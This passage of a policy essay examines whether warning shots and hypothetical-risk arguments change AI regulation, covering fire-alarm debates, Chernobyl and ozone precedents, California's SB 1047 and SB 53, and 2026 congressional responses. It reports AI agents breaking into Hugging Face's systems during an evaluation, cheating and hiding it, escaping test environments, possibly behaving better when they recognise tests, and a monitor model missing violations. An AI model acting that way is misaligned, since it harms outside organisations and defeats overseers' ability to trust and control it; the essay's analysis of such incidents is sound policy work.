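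He also doubted that confident forecasts had much basis. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading, where AI then managed 50 to 60%. Within months, a new method had reached about 70%. In a survey of 352 researchers, one group gave even odds that machines could automate all occupations within 121 years. Another group gave the same odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. The first group had just answered questions about particular occupations, which may have lengthened their estimate, but a gap of 77 years still suggests that few respondents had a firm view.

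A sensible forecaster can fail to give warning too. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on a breakthrough that arrives like this, the best estimate of the time remaining will not shrink as the date approaches.

Parts of the essay have aged badly. Yudkowsky expected that very near the end, it might become just about respectable to say that AGI was ten or fifteen years away. Forecasters now openly discuss AGI arriving in 2027, and Anthropic's draft share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Progress is also easier to follow than rolls of a die, since researchers can extend trends in test scores. But the central prediction, that people would go on disputing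 the signs, has held up well, and the danger is still not common knowledge. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after a series of dire warnings from the industry itself, President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy".

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts agrees that embarrassment, which she calls "fear shame", makes people less cautious than they should be, but she disagrees that anyone needs an alarm to overcome it. Even literal fire alarms often fail to overcome it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with a group of actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where customers had been strangely unwilling to leave, by one account because they wanted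 to pay their bills first.

Grace guesses that fire alarms that work mostly do so by alerting people who have seen little sign of the fire, for example because they are asleep. Alarms also give people a reason to cite for leaving other than their own fear. Authority matters a lot too. In a school or a dormitory, somebody has decided in advance that everyone must leave when the alarm rings, and will be angry with those who don't. Since people have to create alarms, if AI has none, one reason is that nobody with enough authority has set one up.

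Grace also gives examples of societies that acted on a danger without a single moment that convinced everybody. A few scientists worried about certain recombinant DNA experiments, and although other scientists opposed them until the end, their concern led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists discussed how to do such work safely. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and some countries began to ban them. Concern about climate change and Covid also rose without universal agreement. Her closest example to a true fire alarm is the bombing of Hiroshima, which everyone could see at once. Yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. Grace says she doesn't know enough about the decision to be sure what this shows.

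Grace's reply is a good answer to the idea that people will sit in the smoke until they die. Concern about AI has spread roughly as she described, through argument, new evidence, and individuals willing to look silly early. Her reply is weaker on timing, which is most of the problem in a fast takeoff. Chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 on a treaty to phase them out. If the same process took 13 years for AI, it would help only if the first serious warnings came at least 13 years before the danger. Ozone loss was also slow, so people could live with the damage done during the delay and later limit it. Grace acknowledges that this process of gathering evidence and escalating discussion doesn't look obviously equal to the challenge.

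### Why a warning shot might change little

People who have given up on a fire alarm may still hope for a warning shot, and some openly wish for one. They assume an accident would make an abstract danger concrete, but people can usually interpret an accident in several ways. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network during a test, a security engineer may see a badly isolated test, a lawyer may see a crime, and an alignment researcher may see a model that will break rules to reach a goal. All three may be right, but only the researcher's interpretation points to a larger danger.

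The company responsible for a warning shot will probably describe it as a fault that it has found and fixed. That may well be true, but the company can repair the particular weakness without changing whatever made the model exploit it, and the next failure may then be harder to notice. After several such repairs, the record looks like steady improvement, and a politician who has no time to study the details can reasonably conclude that the system is working.

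A warning shot can also push policy the wrong way. Officials alarmed by what AI can do to a computer network may decide that their own country needs stronger AI sooner, to defend itself or to stay ahead of a rival. And a fast takeoff might skip the intermediate failures that would serve as warnings.

Covid is the example pessimists use most, and it was not the first warning about pandemics. Health authorities contained SARS, a related virus, within four months in 2003, and two years later countries strengthened the rules on reporting outbreaks. After the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014, experts again called for better preparation, but governments made no new binding agreement. Then Covid killed millions of people. The treaty that followed, the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025, took more than three years to negotiate. The World Health Organization has no power to enforce it,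 the United States is not taking part, and countries left the rules on sharing samples of dangerous viruses unfinished. If a disaster on that scale leads to so little, we should not expect a data breach to change policy much.

### Shocks that led to agreements

Other disasters changed policy quickly. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government tried to hide the accident, but two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Within five months, countries on both sides of the Cold War had negotiated two binding conventions, one on warning neighbours about nuclear accidents and one on helping each other deal with them. They could move this fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. The Soviet Union was a member, both blocs trusted the agency's experts, and its staff knew how to draft treaties.

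The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on CFCs, also owed much to earlier work. Industry had held off regulation for ten years when scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. By then the UN Environment Programme had built the framework for a treaty, and DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, was developing substitutes it could sell at a profit. The company went from opposing regulation to supporting it, and even the Reagan administration, which generally opposed regulation, pushed for a strong treaty. The first version was modest, but it let governments tighten the limits later. They have since phased out 98% of the chemicals it covers, compared with 1990 levels.

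The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led to reforms in the United States but no treaty, because the harm stayed inside the country and could be addressed there. Little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people fled. A film about a nuclear accident and its cover-up had opened 12 days earlier, and it probably strengthened the public reaction by giving people a similar story to draw on. The American regulator reformed its rules on training and emergency planning. By December the industry had set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their safety, which the world's nuclear operators copied after Chernobyl.

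| Event | Was the cause clear? | Harm | What existed beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Slight, in one country | A national regulator | Domestic reforms, and an inspection body in nine months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Mostly | Worldwide, but largely in the future | A UN framework and substitutes for CFCs | Montreal Protocol in two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Fallout across Europe | The IAEA | Two conventions in five months |
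| Covid, 2020 | Disputed | Enormous, worldwide | The World Health Organization | A treaty in five years, without enforcement |

The amount of harm explains little here, since the worst disaster had one of the weakest results. A clear cause seems to matter more. Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, while governments still argue about whether Covid came from an animal or a laboratory. For a treaty, the harm also has to cross borders or threaten to. Somebody must have a workable policy ready and an institution able to carry it out. Finally, the most powerful players must stand to gain, or at least not lose too much. Covid did not meet this condition because rich countries competed for vaccines and the United States and China blamed each other.

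These conditions come from a few famous cases, and they overlap. They also don't always predict what happens. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA still existed, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. That may be partly because the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gaps.

AI has had one shock of its own, though it was harmless. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and governments paid attention. Several set up AI safety institutes, but Britain's international summit at Bletchley Park a year later produced only a non-binding declaration. The European Union amended an AI bill it was already negotiating, so the binding result once again came where legislation was already under way.

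A shock shortens the policy lag mainly by reducing the time it takes to convince people. The time to legislate depends far more on what people have already prepared. Even the fastest of these responses would be slow in a takeoff. If AI were improving at ten times its historical pace, it would make more than four years' worth of ordinary progress in the five months it took to respond to Chernobyl.

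### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave these figures to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said the agents had also been cheating on the evaluation and spent days trying to hide it. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, told the senators that incidents like this were "our warning shots".

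The cause was unusually clear. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and in September its spokesman called it a warning about the risks of increasingly capable AI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). The same statement shows how a company can present a warning shot as a problem it is already fixing. The spokesman said OpenAI had investigated the incident, had published a detailed report, and was strengthening its security and alignment practices.

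Some members of Congress reacted almost at once. By 23 July, there was a House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, 51 House Democrats called for hearings and signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

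The Senate became much more active in the second week of September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation, saying the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the incident, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. ABC News suggests that lawmakers were responding to the resignation as well as the hack. If so, this supports Grace's view of how alarms work, because the evidence had been public since July but some senators acted only after an insider resigned over safety.

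By early October Congress had plenty of proposals. Roll Call describes three of the bills in the table below, and ABC News describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) covers the bill on AI agents inside computer networks, and *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (IANS, 2026) later covers it under the name Stop Rogue AI Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) covers the liability bill.

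| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and block state laws on AI development for three years |
| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
| Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let Homeland Security order shutdowns |
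| Gottheimer (D) and Lawler (R) | Set standards for finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and company networks |
| Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | Ban superintelligent AI, and pause advanced development until a regulator has made safety rules |
| Hawley (R) and Murphy (D) | Make those who develop or operate AI agents liable for hacking, under criminal and civil law |

So policies were ready when the incident happened, but there were many of them, and no bill had enough support to pass. The Obernolte–Trahan bill was the broadest, but some safety advocates and Democrats disliked it because it would override the states. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and opposed a weak federal standard, while many Republicans wanted industry to lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies "can self-police".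 Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, despite the apparent urgency.

Time was also short. By mid-September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November elections as "essentially shut." Two weeks later, bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Hawley kept pressing for regulation at the hearing, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

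The hearing also showed how competition with China limits a warning shot's effect on policy. Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did, and Senator Gary Peters described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego was not persuaded, and asked why a government that restricts the internet and social media so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy. Nobody at the hearing disputed that the hack was serious, but people who believe America is in a race with China can accept everything Hobbhahn said and still oppose strict rules.

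The White House acted faster than Congress but asked for less. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. According to Basu, it makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to the recent run of safety failures, though it mentions possible future laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". On the same day Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order does not suggest that he was very alarmed.

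OpenAI's behaviour was mixed. On the day of the accord it launched products meant to make AI more independent, and Sam Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The New York Times reported that same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the people best placed to act on the first warning received it and did not act. According to Hawley, Altman also declined an invitation to testify at the hearing.

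Meanwhile a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order forbidding the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". An order would be binding and wouldn't need Congress, but it would only prohibit something that is presumably illegal already. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal laws usually depend on human intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous system. He urged them to consider strict liability, under which a company would pay for serious damage by its agents even if no one had been careless.

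More proposals followed in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two of them, a House draft to make it easier to sue AI developers and a framework for "catastrophic" risks from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. In early December, more than four months after the disclosure, there was still no federal standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections could bring one.

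It is too early to call this warning shot a failure. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry took nine months to set up its inspection body, and a law passed next spring would be about as quick. The AI incident convinced a fair number of legislators within weeks, which is faster than pessimists might have predicted. But it caused no harm that ordinary voters could feel, there was no agreed policy, and the president did not want one. The White House had reacted similarly to Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, with a voluntary program after about eight weeks. Both times, some response came within only two or three months, but it left the decisions with the companies.

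The incident also had the advantage that people heard about it, and they may not hear about the next one. Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers don't know how many such incidents there are, because companies may never report many of them.

### The AI Security Institute incident

In the other July incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a simulated exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute and affected real people and organizations. Because the institute is part of the government, officials had first-hand evidence and didn't have to depend on a company's account.

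It was also clear which model had done it. But Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which is the sort of dispute Yudkowsky expected. If training improved the models, the problem is shrinking, but if they behaved better because they recognised the test, the problem has become harder to detect.

The institute's decision to stop giving models the real internet by default met the conditions from the historical cases, because the remedy was obvious, took little effort, and could be adopted by a single organization without anyone's permission. It protects the public from the next test, but it doesn't make the model itself safer, and Anthropic's customers can still connect its models to the internet.

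## Why arguments about hypothetical risk have struggled with policymakers

The Hugging Face break-in gave senators an event to investigate, but people who warn of a fast takeoff have no such event and must ask for rules based on trends, theory and laboratory tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by over 100 experts commissioned by the countries at the Bletchley summit, describes an evidence dilemma in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Early rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

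The severity of the dilemma depends on how fast AI progresses, which the experts did not try to settle. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, they consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow down, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically as AI speeds up AI research. Politicians have to choose without knowing which of these is happening.

### SB 1047 and the veto

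California faced the dilemma in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophic harm and submit it to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have had to be able to turn their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen this.

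The legislature passed the bill, but many people objected that the harms it aimed to prevent were speculative. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this letter and similar statements from academics and investors. The technology industry also objected on practical grounds that the bill could drive AI companies out of the state and hinder innovation (CNN, 2024).

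Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, took a more complicated position than people often suggest when they cite the veto as a rejection of hypothetical risk. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". But he wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and contrasted the bill with the dozen or more he had just signed on "specific, known risks".

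Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones. That argument was itself a prediction about a risk nobody had observed, even though he asked the bill's supporters for empirical evidence about large models.

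Newsom asked for "empirical trajectory analysis", which is a kind of forecasting and does not require a record of past disasters. Read literally, his standard would let someone argue for a rule from trends in what models can do. Wiener replied in a press release on the California State Senate website that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found it hard to reconcile the veto with Newsom's own call for safety protocols, since the bill's main effect was to require developers to adopt them.

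We can't tell from the veto message how much the lack of evidence mattered to Newsom. A governor who vetoes a bill mainly because an important industry dislikes it has good reason to give a more principled explanation. Newsom opened the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, and other experts would help the state work out "responsible guardrails", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which resulted from this work, took a broader view of evidence than the bill's critics had. One of its case studies describes how oil and gas companies stressed uncertainty about climate change in public although their own research had shown the danger.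 The experts concluded from this that policymakers should use simulations and models to supplement evidence of harm that has already happened.

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
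| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Penalties | The state could sue over harm or an imminent threat of it | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |

The harms in SB 53 are just as hypothetical. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. No AI system had caused such an incident by September 2025. Evidence of what models could do had grown stronger in the meantime, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised their estimates of how much their newest models might help with biological weapons. But the biggest change was in what the law required. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information, including certain incidents and risk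 assessments, and Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it.

The same governor vetoed SB 1047 one year and signed SB 53 the next, though both bills addressed the same industry and kind of risk. This suggests that lawmakers can accept an argument from hypothetical risk if the burden of the resulting measure is small enough. It still took nearly two years, from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, to get a law that restricts very little.

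### Reasons that bear on the risk itself

Some reasons policymakers resist these arguments are also reasons to doubt them. Disagreement among researchers is one, because resolving it would tell us more about the danger itself. Lobbying in Sacramento, however, affects only how people receive the arguments, since AI would be just as dangerous without it.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no record of AI takeovers from which to estimate their probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, conclude that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful because there are "no past data to calibrate our predictions". They are right that this makes precise figures suspect. A legislator who hears 10% from one expert and 0.1% from another cannot check either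 figure against past cases.

A lack of past disasters is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped lull its engineers into neglecting warnings. Judged on those nine flights alone, the chance of failure could have been as high as 28% per flight, because a shuttle that dangerous would still get through nine flights in a row 5% of the time. AI's record is even harder to learn from, because each new model can do things the last one couldn't, whereas Challenger was the same spacecraft on every flight.

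Experts also disagree widely about how likely AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control are, though they broadly accept that AI already causes some harms, such as scams and fake sexual images. Their disagreement is a good reason to be unsure, but officials often treat it as a reason to assume the risk is low. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of some disaster at 1% and the other half at 20%. A government that trusted both halves equally would put the chance at about 10% and take it seriously. Disagreement supports inaction only if the government has some reason to think the low estimates are more accurate.

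People also remember some earlier alarms as false. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that now looks very weak, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 thousands of people, including well-known AI researchers, signed an open letter asking companies to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. The companies did not pause, and nothing terrible had happened by the end of those six months.

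Most of these warnings were not forecasts, so they should not hurt anyone's credibility the way a failed forecast should. OpenAI was being careful with a model it did not yet understand, and the people who signed the letter were asking for time, not predicting a disaster by September. Predictions that can be checked have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project, for example, underestimated the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But politicians, who remember that someone warned them and that nothing happened, are unlikely to make these distinctions.

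### Reasons that only affect the reception

Hypothetical risks compete with present harms for policymakers' attention. The bills Newsom had signed in the month before the veto dealt with risks such as deepfakes and misinformation, which already had victims or at least examples. A legislator with time for only one AI bill can easily justify choosing one of those, and the voters it helps will know about it. People also use the demand for evidence against rules on present harms. Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser whom Casper and colleagues quote, dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because there had not been "massive evidence" of it. Discrimination by software is well studied, so more evidence would probably not satisfy at least some of the people asking for it.

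Some of the people making such demands have commercial interests in AI. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large stakes in AI companies, argued in December 2024 that governments should not change existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of older computer systems. The firm later helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation.

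Industry also influences the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to American federal agencies, summarizes earlier work comparing AI companies with tobacco and fossil fuel firms. The AI companies fund academics, sponsor conferences, and control the data and computing power that independent researchers need. The study distinguishes "honest brokers", who bring evidence that widens the choice of policies, from "issue advocates", who bring evidence that narrows it to the policy they prefer, which a company can do without saying anything false.

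Fear of losing to China is different from lobbying, although lobbyists use it. A rule that slowed only American companies might move the danger abroad without reducing it, so the fear is relevant to whether a particular rule is wise, though not to whether advanced AI is dangerous. Lofgren and her colleagues raised concerns about American competitiveness in their letter about SB 1047, and the same worry came up at the Senate hearing on the Hugging Face incident. An agreement binding both countries would best address this concern, but it is much harder to get than a state law.

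Finally, legislatures have mostly created regulators to deal with demonstrated harm. In 2021 the Biden administration told federal agencies to base their decisions on "the best available science and data". That is a reasonable standard, but there are no data on the effects of a system nobody has built. Some regulators do put the burden of proof on the seller, but they often gained that power only after people had been harmed. An American drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Congress introduced that requirement in 1938, the year after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people.

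### The dispute over the standard of proof

Casper and colleagues accept that policy should rest on evidence, but they object to setting the standard so high that nobody can meet it in time. They also argue that the available evidence is biased in favour of inaction. Companies publish what makes them look good. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, which leaves out most of AI's effects on society. Lawyers advise engineers not to put safety concerns in writing, because a court might see them later.

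Demands for more evidence before regulating AI have parallels in the histories of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, a doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". A 1990 paper called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. With their subjects removed, these statements are hard to tell apart from one in Lofgren's letter about the AI bill SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, concluded after leaving the company that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

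The parallel with tobacco and oil companies is weaker than it first appears. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking killed people, and the oil companies had conclusive research of their own. As far as anyone knows, no AI company has conclusive proof of a coming catastrophe. And an argument is not wrong just because cigarette companies once used a similar one. The comparison works much better for concealment. For example, Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the company's acceleration, and no outsider could have corrected it.

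Ozone depletion is a closer match for hypothetical risk. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on the difficulty scientists faced in trying to prevent harm that they could not yet prove was coming.

#### Rules about conduct and rules about disclosure

Casper and colleagues' practical proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by requiring them to register large models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a fair reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass a process rule sooner, because process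 rules produce the missing information.

They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, records of computing power and protection for whistleblowers. When they checked in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government institute for studying AI. Since then, California has adopted several others through SB 53.

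One can see why the required standard should vary with the kind of rule from a rough calculation. A rule is worth its cost if

**reduction in the chance of disaster × cost of the disaster > cost of the rule**

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A reporting law that costs companies $50 million a year is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by at least 1 in 20,000, while a pause that costs $100 billion a year would have to lower it by at least 1 in 10. These figures are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate the reduction. But opposing the reporting law on these grounds requires confidence that it does almost nothing, which also takes evidence. Still, if the imagined disaster is bad enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any measure at all, so critics of precaution are right to distrust this kind of argument.

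#### The case for waiting

In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other academics argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues single out this article, calling its milestones unworkably vague and pointing out that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. The ties were fair to raise, although they are little evidence of whether the argument is correct. Bommasani and colleagues disclosed several such ties when they published a fuller version in 2025 with three more co-authors.

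In that version, they cite the tobacco and oil companies as examples of how people misuse calls for evidence. They want governments to speed up the production of evidence by encouraging tests before release and requiring companies to disclose more about safety. They also want the protection for outside researchers that some 350 researchers and advocates requested in a 2024 letter, because outside researchers can lose access or face legal action for probing a model's safeguards. Finally, they favour defences that are worthwhile whether or not the forecasts about AI are right, such as better computer security and checks on who buys the materials for a biological weapon.

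This is very close to what Casper and colleagues want. Bommasani and several co-authors also worked on the California report, which led to SB 53, a process law. Both groups would require disclosure now. They disagree about how suspicious to be of people who ask for more evidence, and about how much evidence would justify a rule that restricts development.

People who would wait on such restrictions worry most about locking in mistakes. For example, three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones and put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. This supported Newsom's complaint that the bill covered only expensive models. The first draft of the EU's AI Act had a similar problem because it had no chapter on general-purpose models. Once a rule exists, companies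 build their compliance departments around it and politicians move on to other subjects, so even an obvious mistake can take years to fix.

Casper and colleagues accept that cost and compute are poor measures of danger, but argue that they are good enough for deciding who must file paperwork. If the threshold is wrong, some company files it unnecessarily. This justifies using cost and compute thresholds in process rules, but not in a law that lets the state switch off a model.

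Neither side deals very well with speed. Both describe a sequence in which disclosure comes first, evidence accumulates, and stronger rules follow if the evidence supports them. California needed nearly two years for the first step. If the second and third together took as long, the sequence would last about four years, and a takeoff could begin and end within that time. The case for waiting is strong if progress is slow enough for evidence to build up, but in a fast takeoff, a government that starts with disclosure may never adopt the rules that disclosure was meant to inform.

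### What persuasion research has found

A better message might help if the problem were that warnings about extinction sound absurd. Some critics fear that such warnings draw attention away from existing harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various dangers.

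In a survey experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms whatever they read. But the result doesn't tell us whether catastrophic risks would displace other AI bills in a legislative committee, which has a limited number of days, whereas a survey respondent can worry about both at once.

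The political scientists Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI policy think tank to test messages on more than 7,000 American state legislators, emailing them material and recording who engaged with it. Stories about AI drew about as much engagement as expert information. This is mild evidence against the view that lawmakers are only waiting for better data, though the study measured clicks rather than votes.

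Accounts of face-to-face briefings are more hopeful. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She found that very few were up to date on AI or its risks, but many were willing to listen. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. This is a campaigner's report on her own campaign, and politicians who agree to such a meeting are probably more open to the subject than most. Even so, it suggests that much apparent scepticism comes from a lack of knowledge, which an hour's conversation can sometimes correct.

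A year later, Britain still has no such rules. Individual politicians may be easier to persuade than people in AI safety tend to assume, but their agreement may be harder to turn into law.

### Words and binding measures

Governments have in fact responded to hypothetical AI risks several times without waiting for a catastrophe:

| Date | Response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order, which made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government | Yes, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
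| November 2023 | Declaration at the Bletchley summit | No |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Yes, mainly on disclosure |
| June 2026 | Draft bill on "catastrophic" risks by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Not passed |
| November 2026 | Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" with China | No |
| November 2026 | Prime Minister Burnham's call for agreement on human control | No |

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the draft bill as bipartisan. Its sponsors published it on 4 June, before the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos two months earlier may have helped, but Mythos had not harmed anyone either. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

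Politicians respond to risks they cannot see by making speeches, setting up institutes, and sometimes requiring companies to report, but they have rarely stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do. Biden's executive order on AI came closest to a national rule and lasted less than 15 months, because one president can cancel another's orders.

#### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control of it. He wants the G20 countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency next year. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and the use of AI for good, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office,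 2026).

His warning came largely from a forecast. The day before, the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him a letter, which *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes at length. The institute's leaders wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on more capable systems. They thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but described themselves as "highly uncertain". They also had test results. When the institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review another model's transcripts for known safety violations, Astra missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the other model's reasoning. This evidence concerned a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a head of government took it seriously.

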